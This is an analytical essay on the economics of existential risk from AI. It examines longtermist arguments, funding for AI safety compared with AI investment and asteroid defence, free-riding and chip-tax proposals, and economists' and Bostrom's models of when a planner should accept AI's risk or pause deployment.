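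Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain why wisdom should grow so much or so quickly. For example, international unity would give a government more reason to protect everyone. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people either government represents by less than seven. This reply is weaker than it looks because a government with seven times as much at stake might cut the risk by far more than a factor of seven, especially if unity also ended arms races.

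Settling other planets seems less promising, at least for the next few centuries. It would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, and total existential risk at 1 in 6. A colony on Mars might not escape a hostile AI or a virus carried there by settlers. Some models of economic growth also predict that risk will fall, because richer societies spend more on safety.

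Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils. In the comments on Harris's summary, Larks objected that this possibility is the main reason most people believe the hypothesis. Jeremy Gillen argued that an AI that reliably did what people wanted should permanently reduce other existential risks. Another commenter, titotal, thought it wishful to expect AI to bring every risk close to zero forever. If AI permanently halved a 20% risk, the expected value of the future would rise from 4v to 9v, a large but not astronomical gain.

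Larks has a point, because much of this spending is meant to make AI safer. If safe AI would protect humanity from every other danger, making AI safe is worth far more than removing a similar asteroid risk. But a long delay would leave humanity exposed to those dangers for longer.

Nobody can test the time of perils hypothesis in advance, but it can matter a great deal without being likely. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the risk falls from 20% to 0.1% after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20%. The expected gain from mitigation is then:

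f × v × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 200) = 20.9 × f × v

Averaging the two levels of risk first would be a mistake, because it gives a later risk of about 18% and hides almost the whole gain. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If he is right, the astronomical case doesn't depend on a tiny probability.

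The same arithmetic can give too much weight to tiny probabilities, though. A one in a million chance of a sufficiently vast future would outweigh almost any benefit to people now alive, and many people refuse to let such a small chance decide what they do. One in ten is hard to dismiss as too small, but it is only a guess, and the answer is almost proportional to it.

### The objection from extreme sacrifice

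Shulman and Thornley object that the argument from future generations justifies too much. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would make huge sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Very cautious regulation could also deprive living people of cures for disease.

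If survival is worth 3 million times as much as it is to living people alone, the best level of spending in Jones's model, with the units corrected as in the previous section, is about 97% of GDP a year. Voters would remove any government that tried to spend that much. Shulman and Thornley conclude that a democracy can't adopt such a policy, and they also see moral objections to imposing one.

That doesn't make the argument false. People can have duties they would vote against, and a private donor doesn't need a majority. Bostrom proposes prioritizing existential safety as a rule of thumb for people trying to benefit humanity as a whole, and accepts that there are other moral aims.

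Thorstad replies instead that if existential risk will stay high, the future is probably short, so we are morally required to sacrifice less for it. But even at a constant 20% risk, survival is worth 16 times as much as it is to living people alone, and optimal spending in the corrected model is still about a fifth of GDP.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The most effective measures already pass it, and each extra measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research could halve the chance that it starts to spread, and early detection could halve the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk,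 but adding the other would remove only 0.25 more.

This argument is persuasive for biological defences. For AI, it depends on whether safety research works. If it doesn't, a long slowdown might reduce the risk far more than anything else, but fail the test because living people would lose too much. A government guided only by living people's interests would then leave much of the risk in place.

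Voters may also be willing to pay something for future people. Shulman and Thornley would count that willingness in the cost-benefit analysis. If Americans gave an average of $5 a year, the government would have $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges, which would save few people now alive but could help survivors rebuild. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But people who give these answers in a survey may not be willing to pay taxes to prevent extinction.

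### A larger budget

In Jones's model, even modest concern for future generations raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year. The increase implies that this concern makes survival about 3.7 times as valuable. Both spending figures are affected by the mismatch in units. With the units corrected, the same concern raises the best level from zero to about 5% of GDP.

On that curve, whether to spend anything at all depends on whether future generations count, because Jones assumes that even the first dollar achieves little. Cheaper and more effective measures are worth funding even if future generations are ignored. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme is worth its cost for the protection it gives Americans now alive, if it works as they expect. Counting future people makes that programme more valuable and also justifies spending on refuges, and on safety work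 that costs more than living people would pay for their own protection.

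## If reducing the risk is worth so much, why is so little spent on it?

Donors expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. Jones thinks the United States alone should spend at least 1% of its GDP on reducing the risk, and Gilson puts that amount at more than $310 billion a year. Even the corrected version of Jones's quick estimate comes to more than $50 billion. Companies and governments also pay for safety work, but probably not nearly enough to close the gap.

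### Where the money goes

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) plan to invest up to $828 billion in data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026, with Amazon investing the most, at $220 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Not all of this is for AI development, because the total presumably includes some of Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets, and many of the chips will serve customers instead of training new models. But the total leaves out researchers' salaries. Goldman Sachs forecasts that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years (cited in Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). Anthropic alone has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, according to its stock-market filing (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files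 Its S-1*), though some of that money will probably pay for data centres already counted in the other figures.

The best count of donations is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a grant-making platform updates regularly:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Weak point of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Covers all catastrophic risks, not only AI |
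| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target from a page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | An upper limit that includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | A plan; it had raised just over $60m by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommended grants, which may still change |
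| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | Partly guesses |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | Counts some money twice |

The 2026 total is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Coefficient's public database listed only $287 million of grants for the year by the start of November, although it omits at least one grant of $160 million. Some of the money also pays for efforts to restrain AI. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support speed limits and off-switches for AI as well as safety research.

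Companies' own spending is harder to measure. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). For a company that spends $10 billion a year on research computing, 6% would be $600 million, more than all the donors in the table gave in 2025. But the estimate covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what to count as safety. Anthropic also explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down together.

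The figure in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) is for supervision, so it shouldn't be added to Anthropic's 6%, which is for research. Staff numbers are another rough indication of spending. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Government money is spread across agencies, and the amounts that are easy to find are small. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a fund of just over £27 million for AI alignment research, with part of the money coming from companies and charities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each. Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that Congress and the president were cutting spending on AI risk in the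 2026 budget while keeping the money for asteroid defence.

Spending on safety has grown quickly from almost nothing. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) puts funding for work on catastrophic AI risks at about $50 million in 2020, so donations alone were perhaps eleven times that amount by 2025. The five technology companies still plan to invest about $450 for every dollar that donors expect to give in 2026. That ratio doesn't prove that safety is underfunded, because the cost of data centres doesn't directly affect how much risk another dollar for safety would remove.

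### The price of asteroid defence

Chevalier uses asteroid risk to test whether governments spend as much as the value of a statistical life implies they should, because few people dispute the size of that risk. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of nearby objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but at first Congress provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid.

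An asteroid big enough to threaten civilisation hits the Earth with a chance of about 1 in 700,000 a year. For one that could destroy a city, the chance is 1 in 20,000, but the United States covers only 2% of the Earth's surface, so its own risk is about 1 in a million. Adding the two gives 2.4 in a million. Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has halved this risk, at a cost of $3 billion. Over ten years, then:

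lives saved = 10 × 1.2 in a million × 340 million ≈ 4,100

cost per life = $3 billion ÷ 4,100 ≈ $0.75 million

Jones's figure is $7.5 million, ten times as much. (That is the usual $10 million less a quarter, for the ten years that will pass before the danger arrives.)

The factor of ten is unreliable, however. The calculation assumes that every impact would kill all Americans, but an asteroid that destroys one city wouldn't. Even the two-kilometre asteroid in Posner's example would kill only about a quarter of humanity. If we count only the larger asteroids and suppose that each kills a quarter of Americans, the programme saves about 600 lives, at $5 million each, which is not far below Jones's figure. But Chevalier counts only ten years of benefits from a reduction she describes as permanent. Thirty years of protection would lower the cost to about $1.7 million per life, before the cost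 of continued monitoring.

The $0.75 million is also an average, so it shows that the first $3 billion was a bargain but not what the next $3 billion would achieve. Chevalier assumes that it would achieve just as much, and notes that the implied value of a life would be higher if it didn't. The United States probably does spend too little on asteroids by its own standards, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

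The public doesn't seem to object to spending on risk reduction. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it at all. Respondents didn't have to choose a budget, so this is evidence of goodwill more than of willingness to pay.

### Three explanations

Chevalier's first suggestion is that people may not see extinction as the sum of the deaths it would involve. The asteroid figures support this only weakly, because the value of a life they imply depends heavily on the assumptions. Surveys about extinction, such as the one in the previous section, also don't suggest that people consider it a small matter.

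Her second explanation, that the public finds small risks hard to judge, would mean that politicians come under little pressure to spend. This fits AI better than asteroids. Astronomers can track a particular asteroid and revise the odds in public, as they did with 2024 YR4, whose chance of hitting the Earth peaked at 3% in February 2025. For AI, well-informed forecasters disagree by a factor of more than a hundred, and voters can't check who is right. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* similarly suggests that people don't see how much a smaller risk is worth in money. That may be partly right, but Posner put the asteroid risk into dollars more than twenty years ago. US spending on asteroids has since risen from about $4 million a year to $300 million, though the 2005 law and DART's success presumably contributed more to the increase than putting the risk into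 dollars did.

The third explanation is free-riding, which means enjoying protection that others pay for. Most countries spend nothing meaningful on asteroid defence. Chevalier estimates, generously, that the European Union spends $193 million a year, about half as much per person as the United States.

Free-riding can explain why most countries pay nothing, but it doesn't explain low American spending well. The $0.75 million figure already counts only American lives. At $7.5 million each, the 4,100 American lives would be worth $31 billion, ten times what the programme cost, even if no other country contributed.

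### Who has reason to pay alone?

Suppose some measure would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that is worth $10,000 to each person. The total depends on whose lives the buyer counts:

- For 340 million Americans, it is worth $3.4 trillion.
- For the 10,000 owners and staff of an AI company who count only their own lives, it is worth $100 million.

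If the measure costs $1 billion, the company has no selfish reason to buy it, although Americans as a whole would gain 3,400 times the price. Rich owners might value their own lives at much more than $10 million, but they would have to value them at $100 million on average for the company to break even. Developing AI brings in revenue that the company keeps. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares at valuations of several trillion dollars and face pressure to justify those valuations with better models.

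Real companies spend more on safety than this calculation predicts, because some of their staff care about other people and customers don't want products that misbehave. But a company would need to care a great deal about strangers, or expect a very large commercial return, to spend as much as the protection is worth to everyone.

A large state such as the United States, by contrast, could pay the whole $1 billion and gain far more than it spent, even if every other country benefited without paying. So could a rich country of only 5 million people, because at the same value of life the measure is worth $50 billion to it.

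Free-riding between states matters more when safety is expensive. A programme that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points would be worth $680 billion to Americans, so the United States wouldn't pay for it alone. If the other 8 billion people valued their lives at an average of $2 million, it would be worth another $3.2 trillion to them, and everyone could gain by sharing the cost. A state may also hold back on a cheap programme because it hopes another state will pay first.

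The United States could justify spending many billions on AI safety for its own citizens' sake, so free-riding can't be the main reason it spends so little. Doubt about the risk, or about what spending would achieve, seems a better explanation.

### A shortage of money or of projects?

Donors may also be running short of good projects to fund. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began looking for people to found new AI safety organisations and offered sums from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A funder with plenty of strong applications from existing groups would have less need to look for founders.

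Small projects seem to have the opposite problem. Manifund describes a 2026 grant round that attracted 581 applications for a total of $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but only 33 received money, about $30,000 each on average. Funding the other 58 at that average would have cost about $1.7 million more. But spending an extra $50 billion a year would require research organisations that don't exist yet.

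New donors have also been slow to appear. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said in its July edition that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been giving for a long time, despite the growing attention to AI.

### Making others contribute

Jones ends the 2025 paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems, and use the revenue to fund safety research. A 1% levy on all $828 billion of planned investment would raise about $8 billion a year, more than four times what donors expect to give. Raising 1% of US GDP this way would take a levy of about 37%, and more once companies cut investment in response. Spending on the scale Jones has in mind would need general taxation as well.

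A chip tax would also make AI development more expensive, so it would combine mitigation with some restraint. It wouldn't reward caution, though, because a careful company would pay as much per chip as a reckless one.

If one country introduced the tax alone, others would share the benefits of the research without paying, and some companies would build their data centres abroad. These problems don't rule out a low rate, because the benefit to Americans would cover their $8 billion if the research lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 400,000. Chevalier worries more about costly limits on AI development itself. Other countries might respond by speeding up and taking more risks, which could cancel the benefits of the limits, whereas free-riding leaves the benefits of safety research intact.

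Another proposal is to make companies devote a minimum share of their computing to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, attributes one version to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and asks where the computing should come from. If it comes from customers, they lose some services but AI progress continues at the same pace. Taking it from research on more capable AI slows that progress, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better systems. In Gan's model, a rule that takes computing from customers, most heavily at the start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% in a more dangerous case. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured.

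Requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing for safety work would stop those within the regulator's reach from waiting for one another to pay for it. The companies would have an incentive to relabel ordinary work as safety work, so the regulator would need to inspect how they used the computing.

Companies could also organise this themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. If all three adopt the same costly standard, none is at a disadvantage to the others, but a developer outside the group could ignore the standard and undercut them.

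Conditional pledges deal with free-riding more directly. When the grant-making scheme Lightcone Commons started in 2026, Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other funders put in another $10 million. Any funder who held back risked depriving the scheme of Tallinn's money as well as their own. The scheme now expects to give away about $45 million in its first round. Governments could make similar promises to one another if each could see what the others had paid. The British alignment fund doesn't yet meet that condition. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but nobody has published how much each of them gave.

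## Would a lower risk change the case for developing the technology?

Reducing the risk changes a social planner's decision only if it brings the risk below the highest level the planner would accept. That threshold depends on how much better life would be with the technology than without it. Published thresholds for AI range from almost zero to almost 100%, so many worthwhile reductions in risk would not change the decision.

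### What faster growth is worth

Jones imagines a planner who can run advanced AI for as long as they like. Each year of it raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from running the AI for one more year is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner should continue.

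But as people get richer, an extra dollar adds less to their lives, so they value a year of life at more and more years of consumption. Let v be that value, g the growth that AI brings and δ the yearly risk. The planner should stop when:

v = g/δ

Here g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction however rich they already are. If γ is 2 or 3, their satisfaction can't rise above a fixed limit, however rich they become.

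| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss from another year equals 12% of consumption, while the gain is still only 10%, so the planner never starts, whatever the value of γ.

This has an odd consequence. Suppose safety research halves the yearly risk from 2% to 1%. A planner with a γ of 1 goes from not using AI at all to using it for 40 years, and the chance that AI kills everyone rises from zero to one in three. The planner isn't making a mistake, because they value the growth more than the added danger. But someone who cared mainly about survival would prefer that the research had failed. (Jones chose the 1% and 2% purely as illustrations.)

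In a second version of the model, the planner decides once, at the start, whether to accept a single risk. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 35% when γ is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3. Even if AI immediately made consumption infinite, the highest acceptable risk would be only 7.1% when γ is 2 and 2.6% when it is 3. When γ is exactly 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

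### What longer lives are worth

AI might also cure diseases. If it halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk would then rise from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3.

Most of that jump comes from simple arithmetic. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the death rate, so a life without AI is worth 1/(1% + 1%), or 50 years. A life with AI is worth 1/(1% + 0.5%), or about 67 years. A 25% chance of losing everything reduces that expected value to 50 years, the same as without AI. In this model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do.

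Giving the future more weight has opposite effects in the two cases. If AI brings only infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, because extinction would destroy more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would live longer and the population would be larger.

That last result depends on the choice being between developing AI now and never developing it. If people could have the same AI more safely in fifty years, they would lose very little by waiting, provided the future is long. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be lowered any further.

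### When the planner refuses almost any risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* gives a much stricter answer. In the April 2026 revision, Growiec and Prettner suppose that AI raises growth to 30% a year and discount the future by 3% a year. With γ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner should refuse AI if the chance of immediate extinction exceeds 0.28%. The limit is 45% if γ is 1 and about 1 in 90,000 if γ is 2.

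They also consider an AI that brings rapid growth but is certain to kill everyone later. With γ at 1.5, the planner would accept such an AI only if the deaths came at least 196 years after it took over. If the danger instead kept growing as people consumed more, the planner would never accept the AI.

The 0.28% figure relies on a very high value of life. The published results fit a starting consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living, apparently because consumption is measured in dollars a year and the minimum is set at one dollar. When γ is 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's figure, based on the value of a statistical life, is 6 years. Using 6 in the same calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. With that limit, a planner might still refuse AI, but wouldn't need it to be almost perfectly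 safe.

### Waiting to learn

A planner may also gain by waiting to find out how dangerous the technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that could spread through many sectors of the economy while society learns about the risk of misuse. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

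The case for waiting is strongest when the harm is hard to undo. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing benefits worth 40 and a 20% chance of doing permanent harm worth 100. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100, or 12. Suppose also that waiting a year would reveal which case is true but reduce the benefits from 40 to 38. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 38, or about 30, because the technology would be adopted only if it proved beneficial. Adopting now passes a cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth more than twice as much.

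This works best for dangers that show up early and on a small scale, such as fraud or cyberattacks. It works less well if the danger appears only when AI is powerful enough to cause extinction, because a year of cautious use might reveal very little.

### A risk of up to 97%

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about extinction, gives one of the highest thresholds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people now alive would gain from superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die without some medical breakthrough.

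The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, their yearly risk of death would be about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The inequality holds for any x below about 97%. If people would gain only 20 years, the 1,400 becomes 60 and the threshold falls to 33%.

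Discounting lowers the threshold a great deal. At 3% a year, which Bostrom uses as a middle value, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years today and one of 1,400 years only about 33, so the threshold is 44%. It rises to 72% if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and some of the later models therefore give less weight to years that come after an already long life.

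### How long to wait

In the next model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, but people keep dying while they wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of launching today, and r the rate at which that risk falls. Bostrom shows that the best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the planner should launch immediately. The same formula can be put more simply as a level of risk. The planner should launch once the remaining risk has fallen to:

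(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

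Waits are short when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done.

Mitigation can move the launch date in either direction. If research removes 5% of the risk each year, an early breakthrough that cuts the starting risk from 50% to 20% eliminates a wait of almost nine years. But if the risk starts at 20%, speeding up research so that it removes 20% of the risk each year instead of 5% turns an immediate launch into a wait of more than three years, because each year of waiting then removes more of the risk.

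These waits are probably too short, even on Bostrom's own assumptions about what matters. The model uses a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of 8 billion people. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model implies. With a 20% starting risk and 5% yearly progress, the actual death rate would justify waiting until the risk fell to about 12%. That would take ten years, or somewhat less given the ageing of today's population, whereas the table gives no wait.

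### Fast development, then a pause

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. In the first, developers don't yet have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, so safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but its developers haven't deployed it, so researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work. He expects very rapid progress for the first few weeks or months of this second phase, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

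A pause therefore improves safety most just after AGI becomes available. Suppose the risk at that point is 24% and a year's pause would halve it, raising the chance of survival from 76% to 88%. In Bostrom's model, waiting a year loses about 2.5% of the value, so an 88% chance after the delay is equivalent to about 86% without it, still well above 76%. An extra year of research before AGI might lower the risk only from 24% to 22.8%. After the same deduction, the result is equivalent to about a 75% chance of survival, slightly worse than not waiting.

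In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for pausing looks much stronger than the case for hurrying. At the actual death rate of under 0.8%, even delaying AGI by a year, as in the example, would be slightly worthwhile.

The length of the pause could also depend on test results. In another version of the model, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is and tests it repeatedly as safety work proceeds. Good results justify launching earlier, and bad results justify waiting longer. The tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

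Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse. Development might move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He therefore says that the models alone don't support any particular policy.

### Killing 97% so that 3% live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can also be read as the share of humanity expected to die. One critic pointed out that the calculation therefore treats a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to a plan that is certain to kill a random 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the plan would leave 240 million survivors who could have children, while the gamble would probably leave nobody.

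Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that the later models take more into account. He also said that killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results were the same.

The reply about life expectancy is fair, but the later models have the same feature at lower levels of risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the planner launches when it reaches 32%. The matching plan would kill about 2.5 billion people. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is also somewhat persuasive, but a planner who launches a system with about a one in three chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress.

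The other main objection is that the paper ignores future people, whose interests Bostrom leaves for later work. The omission is a striking change from "Astronomical Waste", in which Bostrom thought a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk was worth millions of years of delay. Responding to critics, Bostrom defended studying existing people's interests separately as one part of a fuller moral view. He also argued that governments already come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live.

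That is probably true of governments, but a little concern for the future would change the answer considerably. In the same example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date for people now alive is in about 9 years, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16% instead of 32%.

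In *Full speed ahead!*, the statistician Haggstrom objects that a count of healthy years leaves out some of people's preferences. He guesses that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, although it bases its argument on surgery, which normally requires the patient's consent.

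People would also disagree about when to launch. If safety research removes 5% of the risk each year, then by the formula, someone with 5 years left to live should favor launching at a risk of 79%, while someone with 60 years left should favor waiting until it is about 23%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch, because many of them are old or sick.

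Superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI and face less risk of dying than they now face in ten years. But the main calculations leave out the chance of such a breakthrough.

### When a lower risk changes the decision

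Suppose safety research could cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. Of the thresholds so far, only one would make the planner change their mind:

| Basis for the threshold | Highest acceptable risk | Decision at 20% | Decision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Jones, faster growth only, γ = 2 | 4.9% | Refuse | Refuse |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* with Jones's value of life | 16% | Refuse | Develop |
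| Jones, faster growth and longer lives, γ = 2 | 29% | Develop | Develop |
| Bostrom, 60 years of life | 33% | Develop | Develop |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | 44% | Develop | Develop |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% | Develop | Develop |

With a risk threshold of 97%, the planner develops AI whether the risk is 20% or 10%, but the lower risk saves 800 million of the world's 8 billion people in expectation. Each person's life expectancy rises by 140 years, from 80% × 1,400 to 90% × 1,400.

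A lower risk can change the decision if AI would extend life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, which puts the threshold at 33%. At a risk of 40%, developing AI would give people an average of 60% × 60, or 36 years, so the planner refuses. If research cuts the risk to 30%, the average rises to 42 years and the planner goes ahead. But the research has added only 2 years per person, because people would have had 40 without AI. It has also raised the chance that AI kills everyone from zero to 30%.

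If nobody could have stopped the technology, the same research would have raised life expectancy from 36 years to 42, a gain of 6 years instead of 2. So mitigation can be worth more when the technology will be built anyway than when a planner can refuse it.

### Would faster growth make humanity safer?

Jones assumes that a world without advanced AI is free of existential risk. If other dangerous technologies already exist, halting development is risky too. Aschenbrenner suggested in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that humanity may be in a time of perils because it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Risk would first rise with economic growth and later fall.

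Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why speeding up growth across the whole economy could lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Humanity would spend less time at each dangerous stage of technology, and it would sooner be rich enough to want more safety. In their model, as Growiec and Prettner present it, the yearly risk is:

constant × C^ε × x^β

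C is consumption, and x is the share of output that people consume rather than give up for safety. Growth in C raises the risk, but people choose a smaller x as they get richer, which lowers the risk. Humanity can avoid eventual extinction only if x falls towards zero fast enough, so that almost all output eventually goes to safety. In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

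Spending less time in danger lowers the total risk. Suppose existing weapons pose a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until someone invents a defence a century from now. The total risk is about 9.5%. If growth doubles and the defence arrives in 50 years, the total risk is about 4.9%.

But this argument does little to support faster AI development. If the main danger is a single 10% risk when people first launch superintelligence, launching it sooner doesn't shorten the exposure and leaves less time for safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is about growth in all sectors, not about pushing one risky technology ahead of the others. They also make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the danger.

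Carl Shulman, who helped design the $400 billion programme of protection against catastrophes, made the more basic criticism that Aschenbrenner's research treats safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity. He thinks this assumes away almost the whole problem. On that assumption, the world would have no nuclear weapons and would have invested enough after earlier coronaviruses to stop Covid-19. If countries could decide together and understood the risks, they could probably have both high consumption and very little existential risk.

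The criticism applies to the other planners too, though their thresholds can still help show whether a global agreement to delay AI would be worthwhile. Shulman's point especially weakens the hope that wealth will bring safety, because a country that fears conquest may keep building dangerous weapons however rich it becomes.

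## Why might rivals go ahead even when they expect to lose by it?

When rival developers decide separately, they can run a risk that they all think is too high. Carl Shulman, who objected to treating safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity, helped build an influential early model of a race in which teams cut back on safety to finish first. In some later models, rivals deploy a technology even though each expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built it.

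These results depend on what each rival expects the others to do. If the harm from a catastrophe would far outweigh the benefit of winning, a developer has reason to hold back, but only while it trusts the others to hold back too.

### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

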